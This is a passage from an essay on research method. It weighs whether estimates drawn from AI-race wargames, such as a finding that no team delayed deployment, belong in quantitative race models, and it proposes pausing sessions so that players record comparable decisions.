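In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks), wargame designer Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce areas for future analysis, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. On that view, the finding that no team delayed deployment is a hypothesis about how people behave at the end of a race, and the next step would be to test it with an experiment, not to put it in a model.

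Researchers who run games as experiments, such as Reddie and Goldblum or Schneider and colleagues, have already estimated the effect of a change in circumstances, though this required simpler games. An article in Lawfare treats teaching, exploration and analysis as separate applications of wargaming, and a game designed for one may work poorly for another.

Modellers can answer that a race model needs some value of *e*, even if it doesn't come from a game, and that without data the modeller will guess, perhaps without saying so. Lempert and colleagues make the related point that building a computer model often forces people to state their assumptions, while the models in people's heads can remain vague and inconsistent. Critics can challenge a published estimate of 0.6, and the game it came from, more easily than an assumption nobody wrote down.

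This is a good argument against hidden guesses, but it doesn't show that a poor estimate is better than an openly stated guess. An estimate from a game with a bias of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.05 will usually be further from the truth than a guess that is typically wrong by 0.2. It will also look more reliable, especially if the players were experts. A modeller who uses such an estimate should publish the weight and any correction for bias next to it, and say at what value of *e* the recommendation would change.

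The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Perla himself long ago proposed a "cycle of research" in which wargames, exercises and analysis work together with real operations and history, as *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (2022) recounts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their sessions that proposals for governing AI should suit a wide range of possible events, and robust decision-making is a method for finding such policies.

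A practical compromise is to stop the session only once or twice, for a few minutes. At each stop, every player would privately write down their beliefs about the risks and then make the decision with the stated 30% and 40%. Those decisions would be comparable across sessions, however the story had gone. The interruptions might reduce the immersion that Perla and McGrady value. Facilitators could check this by running half the sessions without interruptions and comparing what the players say afterwards.
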